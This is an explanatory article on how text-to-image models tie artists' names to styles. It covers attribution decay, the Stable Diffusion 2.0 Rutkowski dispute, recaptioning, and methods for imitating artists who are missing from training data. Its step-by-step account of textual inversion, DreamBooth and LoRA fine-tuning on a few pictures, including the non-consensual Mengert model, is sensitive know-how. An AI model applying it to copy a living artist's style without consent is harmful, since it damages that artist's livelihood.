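Here $p_1$ is the probability that the match stays the same after removing the matched artist, and $p_2$ is the probability that it stays the same after removing another artist chosen at random. If these were 45% and 90%, half of the matches would be false. In the experiments, the rate of false matches rose with the size of the training set.

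### Limits of the ensemble method

Only two of the 24 ensembles treated artists as units. Those two seem to use different collections of art, so the contrast between Campin and Jones may not be due only to the number of images. The largest training set was about 14,000 times smaller than the English part of LAION-5B. Dai and Gifford expect the trend to continue at that scale, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also note that commercial models reproduce a training picture almost exactly at a rate of around one in a million.

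MIT's *When AI art has no author* describes the method as the first exact one for large-scale deletion. It is exact in that the remaining models never saw the removed artist's work. However, *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method leaves a smaller ensemble than training a new one without that artist would. Some of the measured change may therefore come from losing models rather than from losing the artist. That would make images look more dependent on one artist than they are, so it doesn't explain why the changes in the larger ensembles are small.

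The finding also applies only to removing one artist at a time. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) removed many of the most influential training images at once, retrained the model and generated images from the same noise. On a collection of small photographs, this changed the results significantly. A model can therefore depend heavily on a group of artists without depending much on any one of them.

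Dai and Gifford suggest that developers might cite attribution decay in court to dispute having had access to a work. This looks like a weak defence for a developer who downloaded the work, since access doesn't depend on whether the picture affected a particular output. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai whether a generator could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* without training on any of his work. Dai called such cases speculative but thought it possible, because parodies and other traces of the painting might remain in the training data. He added that if training on people's work counts as infringement, developers who infringe more get output that infringes less.

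### Whether attribution decay contradicts the thresholds

The two findings seem to conflict. Verma and colleagues found that a few hundred images determine whether a model can imitate an artist, while Dai and Gifford found that removing all of an artist's images often has little effect on a model.

But the thresholds apply to prompts that name the artist, while attribution decay applies to a given image, whatever prompt produced it. Suppose a developer removes all of Varden's work from the training data. A request for "a harbour at dusk" will probably produce almost the same picture as before, because the data still includes thousands of other harbours. A request for a harbour in the style of Ilse Varden will probably change much more, since few other pictures have her name in their captions. Joram Pell is already in this position with any model trained on LAION-5B.

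The experiments on attribution decay didn't cover requests that name an artist. Dai and Gifford tested text prompts only with photographs of faces. A direct test would ask a model trained on captioned art for an artist by name, before and after removing that artist from the model, and compare the results.

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) retrained a model without one of two styles and measured how well it removed noise from pictures it hadn't seen. The model's errors on pictures in the missing style changed more than when the same number of pictures was removed at random. It therefore matters whose pictures are missing, even when the number is the same, although the experiment measured denoising errors and not how finished images looked.

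Murata and colleagues tested prompts that call for a particular style. They started from a fixed generator and trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of several invented characters and virtual artists. For each prompt, a formula sets how much each adapter contributes, based on how well the prompt fits that source's captions. Removing an artist by deleting their adapter mainly changed the images that had relied on that artist. Their design makes this result more likely because it keeps what the model learns from each artist separate, whereas ordinary training mixes it together.

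The 2024 version suggested that artists with too few images to meet the thresholds are safe from imitation. Attribution decay weakens that conclusion, because if other people's pictures contain the same features, a user may get close to an artist's style by describing it instead of naming the artist. The thresholds also apply only to a model's original training. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on chosen images, can work with far fewer pictures.

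## How an artist's name becomes attached to a style

A model can train on enough of Ilse Varden's pictures to pass the imitation threshold and still fail to imitate her style when a prompt names her. A prompt contains only text, so the generator needs a link between her name and the look of her paintings. That link depends on both the text encoder and the denoiser, which developers often train on different data.

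### From letters to brushwork

Suppose someone types "a railway station by Ilse Varden" into Stable Diffusion 1.5.

1. A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list of about 49,000. A common word such as "station" is one token. A rare surname isn't on the list, so the tokenizer builds it from fragments, perhaps "var" and "den".
2. The text encoder looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token. At this stage, "den" has the same numbers in every name that contains it.
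3. The encoder's layers then combine information from different tokens. In CLIP, each token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so the final numbers for "den" can represent the whole name.
4. At each denoising step, the denoiser compares each small area of the noisy latent with every token, and draws more heavily on the tokens that match that area best. This is called cross-attention.

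In symbols, cross-attention is

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$ comes from the areas of the picture, and $K$ and $V$ come from the tokens. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each token matches each area, $d$ is the length of the lists being compared, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If "railway", "station" and the end of "Varden" score 1, 2 and 1 for some area (ignoring the other tokens), their weights are about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The denoiser then adds up the tokens' contributions, $V$, in those proportions.

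Varden's name gets a fifth of the weight here, but that helps only if its contribution pushes the picture towards grey-green water and heavy outlines. Joram Pell's name might get just as much weight and contribute nothing useful. Turning up the setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely doesn't help, because that setting exaggerates the prompt's effect on the picture, and Pell's name has no useful effect.

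A model can learn an artist's style from training pictures without connecting it to the artist's name. If most of Varden's paintings came from print shops, the denoiser may have learned to associate her palette with "blue wall art" instead. Artists' usernames cause a similar problem. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for a group of artists suing Stability AI and other companies, notes that some captions in LAION-5B identify artists by their usernames on the art site DeviantArt. The illustrator Greg Rutkowski is "88grzes" there, and the photographer Jingna Zhang is "Zemotion". A picture captioned only "dragon by 88grzes" does little to teach a model to connect the name Greg Rutkowski with his style.

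Some names also have a stronger effect than others. In *Investigating Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (the conference version of the paper behind the style embeddings), Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues asked a generator for paintings in the style of two artists at once. The artist whom the model imitated better on his own usually dominated the result, whichever name came first. In one exception, Pablo Picasso's cubism dominated Gustav Klimt's style, although the model scored slightly higher at imitating Klimt. The researchers suspect that the dominant styles are more common in the training data, but they tried only five artists and call the findings preliminary.

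### The prompt that stopped working

Rutkowski paints dragons, wizards and castles in a classical manner, for games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In September 2022, MIT Technology Review reported in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* that his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a site that collected images made with Stable Diffusion, compared with about 2,000 for Picasso's. The article suggests several reasons, including the English alt-text that Rutkowski added to his work online and the use of his name in an example prompt for an earlier generator, Disco Diffusion.

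His popularity with users didn't mean that he was common in the training data. On his website, the writer Andy Baio (2022) describes a searchable index of 12 million training images that he built with Simon Willison. Only 15 of the captions mentioned Rutkowski, compared with 9,268 for the painter Thomas Kinkade. The 12 million were about 2% of the 600 million images in the aesthetic subset, so if he was equally common in the rest, the whole subset had

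$$\frac{15}{0.02}=750$$

captions with his name. That would be well above the threshold of roughly 200 images for modern artists, even if only 60% of the pictures showed his work. But the 12 million were the images with the highest aesthetic scores, not a random sample, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022. *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed with the company's support. Earlier versions had used OpenAI's CLIP. The announcement, which didn't mention artists, also said that the company had trained the new generator on an aesthetic subset of LAION-5B and used a filter to exclude adult content.

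Users soon noticed that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer produced images resembling his work. O'Connor (2022), in *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2*, compared versions 1.5 and 2.0 using the same prompts and settings, and found that 1.5 was clearly better at imitating his style. Adding descriptive words, without naming an artist, made version 2.0's images more stylised, but they were still not as good as those from 1.5. O'Connor calls the experiments neither rigorous nor exhaustive, but the difference was large.

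### Whether Stability AI removed his work

Three explanations have circulated since then, and they differ on what happened to Rutkowski's pictures.

The earliest explanation comes from Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, who answered complaints within days of the release. He told The Verge, "There has been no specific filtering of artists here," according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version*. On Discord, he attributed the change to the new encoder: "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

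The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* gave a different account at the time, saying that Stability AI had kept the works of famous modern artists but deleted the artists' names from the captions. The article cited no source for this.

The third explanation is that Stability AI excluded Rutkowski's work altogether. The most authoritative-looking source for it is a paper by Somepalli and colleagues, which appeared at a major computer vision conference. They used version 2.1 to generate pictures in the style of 96 artists and compared them with each artist's typical work. Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov scored high, while Rutkowski and the Chinese illustrator Ruan Jia scored low, although version 1.4 had captured both illustrators' styles. The researchers write that they learned only after finishing the study that Stability AI had excluded Rutkowski's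 work. They suggest that the company had also excluded five other artists, including Ruan Jia, or had removed their styles from the finished model.

The conference paper's only evidence for the exclusion is a Decrypt news story headlined "Greg Rutkowski Removed from Stable Diffusion But Brought Back by AI Artists". The story appeared months after Mostaque's denial and mainly reported that a user had trained an adapter to restore the style. Futurism, retelling Decrypt's story, describes the change as "a few steps below" removing Rutkowski's work from the training materials. The paper's claim is therefore no better supported than the news story. The low score doesn't show which of the three explanations is correct, because it would be expected under all three.

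Other evidence favours Mostaque's account:

- Stable Diffusion 1.x learned Rutkowski's style with LAION's pictures. OpenAI's CLIP supplied the embeddings of his name, but the denoiser never saw OpenAI's images. LAION's data must therefore have contained enough of his work, or of work like it, for version 1.x to produce a good imitation.
- The lawyers' complaint includes an exhibit of Rutkowski's pictures from LAION-5B, which the artists found by searching for their names on two public websites. This doesn't prove that the pictures passed the filters for version 2.0, but LAION itself had not left him out.
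- People's names became less effective too. Verma and colleagues found a higher imitation threshold for politicians' faces in version 2.1 than in any 1.x model, and nobody has suggested that Stability AI removed politicians.

The adult-content filter is another possible cause, since it could have excluded some of Rutkowski's paintings by mistake. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data. According to the company's model cards, version 2.0 excluded any image whose estimated probability of being unsafe was above 10%. For version 2.1, the company raised the limit to 98% and trained version 2.0 further on the larger selection. Pictures of people improved, but O'Connor found that Rutkowski's style was still much weaker than in 1.5. The filter therefore probably wasn't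 the main cause, although the short extra training might not have undone its effect.

Mostaque's explanation has its own weaknesses. He also said of OpenAI's CLIP that "nobody knew what was in it", so he must have inferred its "loads" of artists from how it behaved. He also had reasons to be careful about what he said. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, notes that Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss whether the company wanted to avoid lawsuits, and thinks it reasonable to assume that it did. But a company could choose a new encoder partly for legal reasons without deleting anybody's pictures.

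The cause is uncertain mainly because Stability AI changed several things at once. Its code repository, *Stable Diffusion 2.0* (2022), states that the company trained the new model from scratch, so nobody can attach the new encoder to the old denoiser and see whether it still imitates Rutkowski. A proper test would train the same denoiser twice on the same pictures, once with each encoder. A check that needs less computation is to count the image-caption pairs in LAION-5B's table that name him and pass version 2.0's filters, since the table contains the safety estimate for each pair. If hundreds pass, the filters can't explain why version 2.0 fails to imitate him.

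The change of encoder is the most likely main cause, and the claim that Stability AI excluded Rutkowski's work is probably wrong. OpenAI's CLIP may already have placed his name close to words such as "fantasy", "dragon" and "epic". The denoiser could then have drawn on thousands of pictures by other fantasy painters and needed only a few hundred of Rutkowski's own to refine the result. If OpenCLIP encoded his name much like any other Polish surname, the denoiser had to learn the connection between his name and his style from his pictures alone.

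### Each part has its own cutoff

OpenCLIP's training data, from LAION, ran into 2021, while OpenAI trained CLIP, the encoder it replaced, on data up to 2020. Rutkowski's name still lost its effect, so a later cutoff doesn't guarantee that an encoder represents a particular artist better. The sources and selection of the data also matter.

The text encoder's training cutoff can be a separate obstacle for artists who became active after it. Suppose a developer trains a denoiser on pictures from 2025, including several hundred by Joram Pell with his name in the captions, but uses a text encoder from 2021. The encoder still turns Pell's name into numbers that differ from those for other names, so the denoiser can learn to connect them with misty harbours. But the encoder has not learned to associate the name with his work, so the denoiser probably needs more of his pictures than it would with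 a newer encoder.

Old encoders remained in use for years. These are the encoders of some well-known generators whose developers have named them:

| Generator | Released | Text encoder | What is known of the encoder's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | 2022 | OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million unpublished pairs, up to 2020 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | 2022 | OpenCLIP | English pairs from LAION-5B, crawled by January 2022 at the latest |
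| SDXL | 2023 | OpenAI's CLIP and a larger OpenCLIP | As in the two rows above |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | The same two types, plus Google's T5 | For T5, web text from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images | Unpublished; the encoder came out in January 2025 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | A Mistral model that accepts text and images | Unpublished |
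| FLUX.2 [klein] | January 2026 | Qwen3, a language model | About 36 trillion tokens of text, sources mostly unnamed; the encoder came out in April 2025 |

Stable Diffusion 3 came out in 2024, but its three text encoders were trained only on material published no later than January 2022. One of them, T5, was trained on text from 2019 or earlier and no images, so its training never linked an artist's name to a picture.

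The language models that have replaced CLIP in newer generators were trained on far more text. Some of that text may describe an artist's work, so the embedding of "Joram Pell" might reflect reviews that mention mist and harbours, even if the denoiser was never trained on his paintings. The generated images could then resemble his paintings more in subject than in brushwork. However, the language models' developers publish little about the training text, so outsiders can say only that it predates the model's release.

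A prompt that names an artist can also fail because the developer blocks it. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in 2025, it made the system refuse requests for the style of a living artist. Users can't tell from such a refusal whether the model could have imitated the artist.

### Captions written by a model

Even a recent encoder and a recent crawl don't help if the captions leave out the artist's name. Recaptioning often has this effect, because the model that writes the new descriptions works mainly from the picture. For *Harbour at Dusk*, it might write:

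"An oil painting of fishing boats in a grey-green harbour at dusk, with heavy dark outlines and lamplight on the water."

For most purposes, this caption is better than the gallery's because it mentions the boats, the colours and the light, which helps the generator learn to follow detailed prompts. But it omits the name "Ilse Varden", which was in the gallery's alt-text. A captioning model usually can't tell who painted a picture unless the artist is famous or the signature is legible. Recaptioning is therefore more likely to keep van Gogh's name than Varden's, since the model may well recognise a *Sunflowers*. It also adds the captioning model's own training cutoff, because a model trained before 2023 can't recognise a painting by Pell.

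OpenAI's 2023 paper on DALL-E 3, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, made training on synthetic captions widely known. The researchers trained the generator with 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones, after finding that pictures matched their prompts better as the share of synthetic captions rose. They also found that the captioning model invented details, such as the wrong species for a drawing of a plant. A caption that named the wrong artist would teach the generator to connect one painter's name with another's work.

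For Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, Stability AI used an even split of original captions and captions written by a model. Its researchers kept the originals because the generator might otherwise lose the ability to depict things that the captioning model couldn't recognise. In a test on a smaller model, the mixture raised the success rate on GenEval, a benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts, from about 43% to 50%. GenEval tests things such as whether a picture contains two objects or a given colour, so it can't show whether any artists' names were lost.

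The effect on an artist is easy to estimate. If a share $q$ of captions is synthetic, and a share $r$ of those keep the artist's name, then $N$ pictures that originally carried her name provide

$$N_{\text{named}}=N\left[(1-q)+q\,r\right]$$

named examples. Take Varden's 240 pictures and assume that no synthetic caption names her, so $r=0$. With Stable Diffusion 3's mixture, 120 named examples remain, and with DALL-E 3's only 12. In 2024, Verma and colleagues put the threshold for modern artists in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 198.

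The comparison is rough because that threshold comes from a model trained on original captions. Developers may also choose between the two captions at random each time a picture is used in training, so all 240 pictures could appear with her name at some point, but less often. Nobody seems to have measured how recaptioning changes the imitation threshold.

Recaptioning was still common in 2025, but some developers had begun to preserve names. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen-Image describes three kinds of training caption: original web text, descriptions written by a model, and combinations of the two. Tencent's report on HunyuanImage 3.0 from the same year describes tools that identify named entities and written text in the pictures so the captions can include them. Oh and colleagues' 2026 audit of DataComp examined recaptioned pairs, so recaptioning also affects public datasets. The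 share of synthetic captions used to train the newest commercial generators is mostly unknown.

If the captioning model receives the gallery's alt-text along with the picture, it can write a detailed description that keeps Varden's name, which raises $r$. At $r=0.8$, even DALL-E 3's mixture would leave about 194 named examples instead of 12. But this method can't supply a name that the web page never gave.

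## Imitating an artist who is missing from the training data

A model trained on data from 2021 has nothing to connect with Joram Pell's name, but its training data includes plenty of other people's pictures with misty harbours and loose brushwork. A cutoff therefore limits what users can get by naming an artist more than it limits what the model can draw, and users can often get round it by supplying the missing information in another form.

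In *Invasive Diffusion*, the writer Andy Baio (2022) recounts asking Stable Diffusion for his own portrait and getting pictures that didn't look like him, because too few photographs of him were in its training data. He then trained the model further on 30 photographs. This took about 20 minutes and cost about 40 cents, and afterwards the model could draw him as a Viking, a Greek statue or a muppet.

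Users have four main ways to do the same for an artist's style:

| Route | What changes | Pictures needed | Needs access to the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the style | Only the prompt | None | No |
| Learning a new word | One added entry in the text encoder's word list | 3 to 5 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, or training an adapter | The model's weights, or a small set of added ones | From 3 to about 50 | Yes |
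| Supplying reference images | Only the input | One or more | No |

### Describing the style in words

Describing an artist's style in the prompt adds nothing to the usual price of generating a picture. Someone who wants a picture in Pell's style can ask for a foggy harbour in pale greys, painted loosely, with each boat a single stroke, but many painters would fit that description.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, tested how well an image generator can reproduce an object from a written description. They showed online workers four pictures of an object and asked them to describe it so that an artist could recreate it. For each object they collected five descriptions of up to 12 words and five of up to 30. A latent diffusion model trained on LAION-400M then made pictures from the descriptions. The pictures usually had the object's most obvious features but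 lacked finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. The descriptions also made the model worse at following the rest of the prompt, such as a request to put the object on the moon.

Those tests used objects, not painters' styles, and the model is now very old. Current generators follow long prompts much better, so a careful description probably gets closer to Pell's style today than in 2022, though it still can't convey anything nobody can put into words.

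### Learning a new word

Textual inversion, the method that Gal and colleagues proposed, replaces the description with an invented word. A user who has the model's files can add an entry, with its own numbers, to the text encoder's list of tokens. For Pell's style, it would work like this:

1. The user invents a word, which the researchers write as $S_*$, and starts it off with the numbers of an ordinary word that roughly fits, such as "painting".
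2. The program pairs three to five of Pell's pictures with texts such as "A painting in the style of $S_*$".
3. It measures the denoiser's error on those pictures, as in the original training.
4. It adjusts the numbers for $S_*$ to make the error smaller, and leaves everything else alone.

In symbols, it looks for

$$v_*=\arg\min_v \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y_v))\rVert^2\right]$$

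where $v$ is the new word's list of numbers and $y_v$ is a text that contains the word. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ and the text encoder $\tau_\theta$ stay fixed. The researchers ran 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two V100 graphics processors. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, where each token has 768 numbers, the new word would take up about 3 kilobytes.

The denoiser doesn't change, so it must already have been able to make any picture that the new word produces. Gal and colleagues learned words for the styles of two illustrators, QinniArt and David Revoy, and used those words to generate new scenes. This is good evidence that a word for an artist's style can be the only thing a model lacks to imitate it. It isn't conclusive, because LAION-400M may already have contained pictures by both illustrators, and the researchers mostly picked the best of 16 results for each prompt.

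The closer the new word's numbers stay to those of ordinary words, the better the word combines with the rest of a prompt, but the less exactly it reproduces the source pictures. Gal and colleagues found that the method captures a subject's general character better than its precise shapes, which they think is often enough for making art.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

If the denoiser couldn't produce Pell's style at all, a new word for it would not help. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to textual inversion, and its own method changes the model's weights.

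DreamBooth also needs only three to five pictures. The user labels each one with a rare token [V] and an ordinary noun, such as "a [V] dog". A familiar word such as "special" would work less well, because training would first have to undo its usual meaning. A random string such as "xxy5syt00" is no better, since the tokenizer may split it into single letters, which already have learned associations. DreamBooth therefore searches the tokenizer's vocabulary for tokens that rarely occur.

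Training every layer on a few pictures of one dog has a side effect, which is that the model starts to forget what other dogs look like. To prevent this, the researchers first had the unchanged model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs, and then trained on both sets together:

$$L = L_{\text{new}}+\lambda L_{\text{own}}$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the denoising error on the user's pictures, $L_{\text{own}}$ is the error on the pictures the model generated, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the second error. With $\lambda=1$, about 1,000 training steps were enough, which took five minutes for Stable Diffusion on one A100 graphics processor.

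When people compared DreamBooth with textual inversion, 68% of their answers favoured DreamBooth for likeness to the subject and 22% favoured textual inversion. For following the prompt, 81% favoured DreamBooth and 12% favoured textual inversion. The comparison covered 30 objects and animals, so DreamBooth's advantage may be larger or smaller for styles.

Google announced DreamBooth in August 2022 but withheld the code, citing the risk of misuse. An engineer at Amazon's cloud division published a version for Stable Diffusion 11 days later.

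### The Hollie Mengert model

Within two months of DreamBooth's release, a Reddit user had used it, without asking her, to train an image model on the work of Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles. Mengert heard about it from an email. Andy Baio interviewed both her and the Reddit user.

The Reddit user was Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada who wanted to make comic books and had trouble getting a consistent two-dimensional style out of Stable Diffusion. He didn't know Mengert's work. Another user had been trying to fine-tune a model on it, with poor results, so Kalu improved the selection of images, trained a model himself on 32 of her illustrations and published it the next day. Training took about two and a half hours on a rented graphics processor and cost less than $2. Anyone could download the model and type "holliemengert artstyle"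 to get her style.

Mengert told Baio that finding her name on the tool felt invasive, and that she would have refused if Kalu had asked. She couldn't have given permission for some of the pictures anyway, because they belong to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House.

She also didn't think the model imitated her well. In her view it picked up brush textures, colours and some shapes, which she called "the most surface-level area of art". She prides herself on expressive, relatable characters, and she didn't recognise her own decisions in the ones it drew. Researchers' style scores probably measure the qualities she considers superficial better than the ones she found missing, so a high score may not mean the artist would recognise the work as hers.

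Kalu believed the training was legal and that nobody can copyright a style. But he conceded that this case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". When Baio told him how Mengert felt, he renamed the model "Illustration-Diffusion" within minutes and added a note that she had no connection with it. He couldn't change the phrase that triggers her style, because the model had learned it in training. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic artist James Daly III.

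Mengert had been working since 2011, so she didn't start too late to be in the training data. If Stable Diffusion couldn't imitate her before fine-tuning, the more likely reason is that its data contained too few pictures with her name. Fine-tuning on 32 pictures was enough to imitate her, while a model seems to need 200 or more of an artist's pictures in its original training.

### Adapters

DreamBooth produces a complete copy of the model for each artist, which for Stable Diffusion was about 4 gigabytes. An adapter avoids this by leaving the model as it is and storing only the changes, in compressed form. The usual kind, LoRA, was developed for language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in *LoRA* (2021) because each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 took up 350 gigabytes.

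Most of a network's weights are in matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix $W$. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small, often between 1 and 16. Training starts with $B$ full of zeros, so at first $W'$ equals $W$ and the model behaves as it did before. (In practice the program also multiplies $BA$ by a constant, which sets how strongly the adapter acts.)

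As an example, take a matrix that turns the 768 numbers of a token into 1,280 numbers for the denoiser. Full fine-tuning would adjust

$$1{,}280\times 768 = 983{,}040$$

numbers. A LoRA of rank 4 adjusts

$$4\times(1{,}280+768)=8{,}192$$

which is 120 times fewer. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, also at rank 4, and reduced the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

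The price of the saving is that $BA$ can't be just any matrix. At rank 1, every row of it is a multiple of the same row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\\6&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The adapter can therefore change the model in only a few directions at once. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task rarely needs more, and in their tests on language tasks LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. A few directions could plausibly be enough for one painter's style too, since the model can already draw harbours and only has to draw them differently.

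Users can add an adapter to a model, remove it and add another, so one copy of Stable Diffusion can imitate hundreds of artists. One user restored Greg Rutkowski's style to Stable Diffusion 2.0 with an adapter. An adapter works only with the model it was made for or a closely related one, so when a developer releases an entirely new generator, someone has to retrain the adapters.

### A model trained only on photographs

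Adapters might work well only because the underlying model was already trained on millions of paintings. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a generator only on photographs and then teaching it one painter's style at a time.

They started with about 10 million photographs with captions written by a model. They removed images whose captions contained art-related words, then used CLIP to remove images that matched art-related terms, which left 9.11 million. They trained the autoencoder and the denoiser from scratch on these images. For the text encoder, they used BERT, a language model trained only on text, instead of CLIP's, because CLIP has learned from pictures of art.

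To check the filter, the researchers examined 10,000 images from before filtering and 10,000 from after. The number containing some form of art fell from 315 to 71. None of the 71 was a painting, and more than half were photographs of sculptures. With a sample that size, the usual statistical rule allows for as many as 2,700 paintings in the full set. That is still far fewer than the more than 191 million images with artwork that the researchers estimate were in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data.

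They then trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists from WikiArt, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist (about 22 on average). To judge the results, they used the style embeddings of Somepalli and colleagues and a survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants saw three real works by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures better matched the artist's style. After discarding unreliable participants, the researchers had 2,242 answers from 42 people.

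These are the scores for generating new pictures in an artist's style:

| Method | Underlying model | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on the artist's paintings | Photographs only | 0.34 |
| Artist's name in the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.22 |
| Reference image, no training | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.47 |
| Reference image, no training | Photographs only | 0.22 |

Participants preferred the adapter to Stable Diffusion with the artist's name in 76.2% of comparisons. The adapter did slightly worse at depicting what the prompt asked for, with a score of 0.21 against 0.26. (The style scores aren't comparable with those of Verma and colleagues, who compared each picture only with the most similar training images.)

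The fairest comparison is between adapters on the two models, because only the underlying training differs. Ren and colleagues made this comparison on a related task, repainting an existing picture in an artist's style. Participants preferred the photographs-only model in 52.6% of cases, so training on millions of artworks gave Stable Diffusion no visible advantage.

For the photographs-only model, every painter was missing from the training data, much as Pell is from LAION-5B. But the 17 artists had distinctive styles, and the researchers hand-picked paintings that were consistent in colour, brushwork and content. Imitating an artist whose work varies more might take more pictures. The researchers also compared their model with a generator from 2022, and didn't test whether the artists themselves, or people who know their work well, would accept the imitations.

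Ren and colleagues present the result as a way to build generators that learn only from artists who consent. They also acknowledge that leaving art out of the training data may do little to protect a style if anyone can add the style later with a handful of pictures.

### Living artists with unpublished work

The best test of fine-tuning on living artists comes from a project to prevent it. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, adds faint changes to a picture before the artist posts it. The changes shift the picture's features towards a different style, so a model that trains on it learns that style instead of the artist's. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) first had to establish how people imitate artists in practice.

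The simplest method is to put the artist's name in a prompt. Shan and colleagues found that this works for famous artists but often fails for others, and that fine-tuning the model on those artists' pictures improved the imitations considerably. Fine-tuning needed as few as 20 pictures and took about 18 minutes on a GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016. In their tests, they used a captioning model to describe each picture, added the artist's name to the description, as in "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh", and trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the captioned pictures for 3,000 steps.

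Fine-tuning needs so few pictures partly because it repeats each one many times. With 32 pictures per step and about 24 different ones to choose from, the model trains on each picture roughly 4,000 times, always with the artist's name.

Four professional artists gave the researchers between 26 and 34 private works each. Using perceptual hashes, the researchers checked that none of these works was in the public datasets behind such generators, including LAION-5B. For comparison, they used 195 historical artists, some of whose work the generators had certainly seen. Artists who took part in a survey then looked at imitations and originals side by side and rated how well the style had been protected. These are the shares who considered the protection successful:

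| Generator | Artists imitated | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Four current artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Historical artists | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega | Four current artists | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | Historical artists | 29.8% | 96.8% |

The most relevant column is the one without Glaze, where low numbers mean that the imitation worked. Stable Diffusion imitated both groups almost equally well, so whether the pictures were in its training data seems to have made little difference. The choice of generator mattered far more.

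This result is weaker because it comes from only four artists and the check covered only the private works. At least one of the four was well known, so LAION-5B may well have contained other pictures by these artists. The photographs-only experiment is stronger evidence for an artist who is entirely absent from the training data.

Glaze protected the current artists slightly better than the historical ones. The researchers suggest that the generators had already learned the historical artists' real styles, which makes it harder to train them on false ones. If so, Pell would be easier to protect than Ilse Varden, whose older, unprotected pictures are already in LAION's list. Shan and colleagues warned that Glaze would not stop every future attack, and later studies found ways to weaken such protections considerably.

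### Reference images and web search

The last route is to upload one or more of Pell's paintings with the prompt and ask for a railway station in the same style. Unlike fine-tuning, this requires no technical effort and doesn't need a model whose weights are available. The model uses the paintings only for that request or conversation, and its weights stay the same.

In the experiment with photographs, the reference-image method depended most on the model's earlier training. It scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 on the model trained on almost no art. A 2021 cutoff is a much milder handicap, because a model from that time was trained on many paintings, though none by Pell.

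The leading commercial generators now accept reference images as a standard feature. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* described the 2025 model as able to learn from pictures that users upload. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the version released in September 2026 is better at carrying a subject from a reference photo into new settings and visual styles. OpenAI also reports that this version reproduces visual styles better, but gives no figures for how well it picks up an unfamiliar painter's style.

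Google's current image models are called Nano Banana. *Developer Guide*, a tutorial from March 2026, gives a limit of 14 reference images for Nano Banana 2. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*, each reference image uses 1,120 tokens, the same number as a finished picture of standard size. Fourteen pictures by Pell would therefore use 15,680 tokens, and the user has to send the pictures again with each new request.

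Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes at the start, whereas a user who relies on reference images pays for every picture. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*, The Decoder prices one high-quality picture from the version released in April 2026 at $0.211. Ten such pictures cost $2.11, slightly more than Kalu paid to train his model of Mengert's style.

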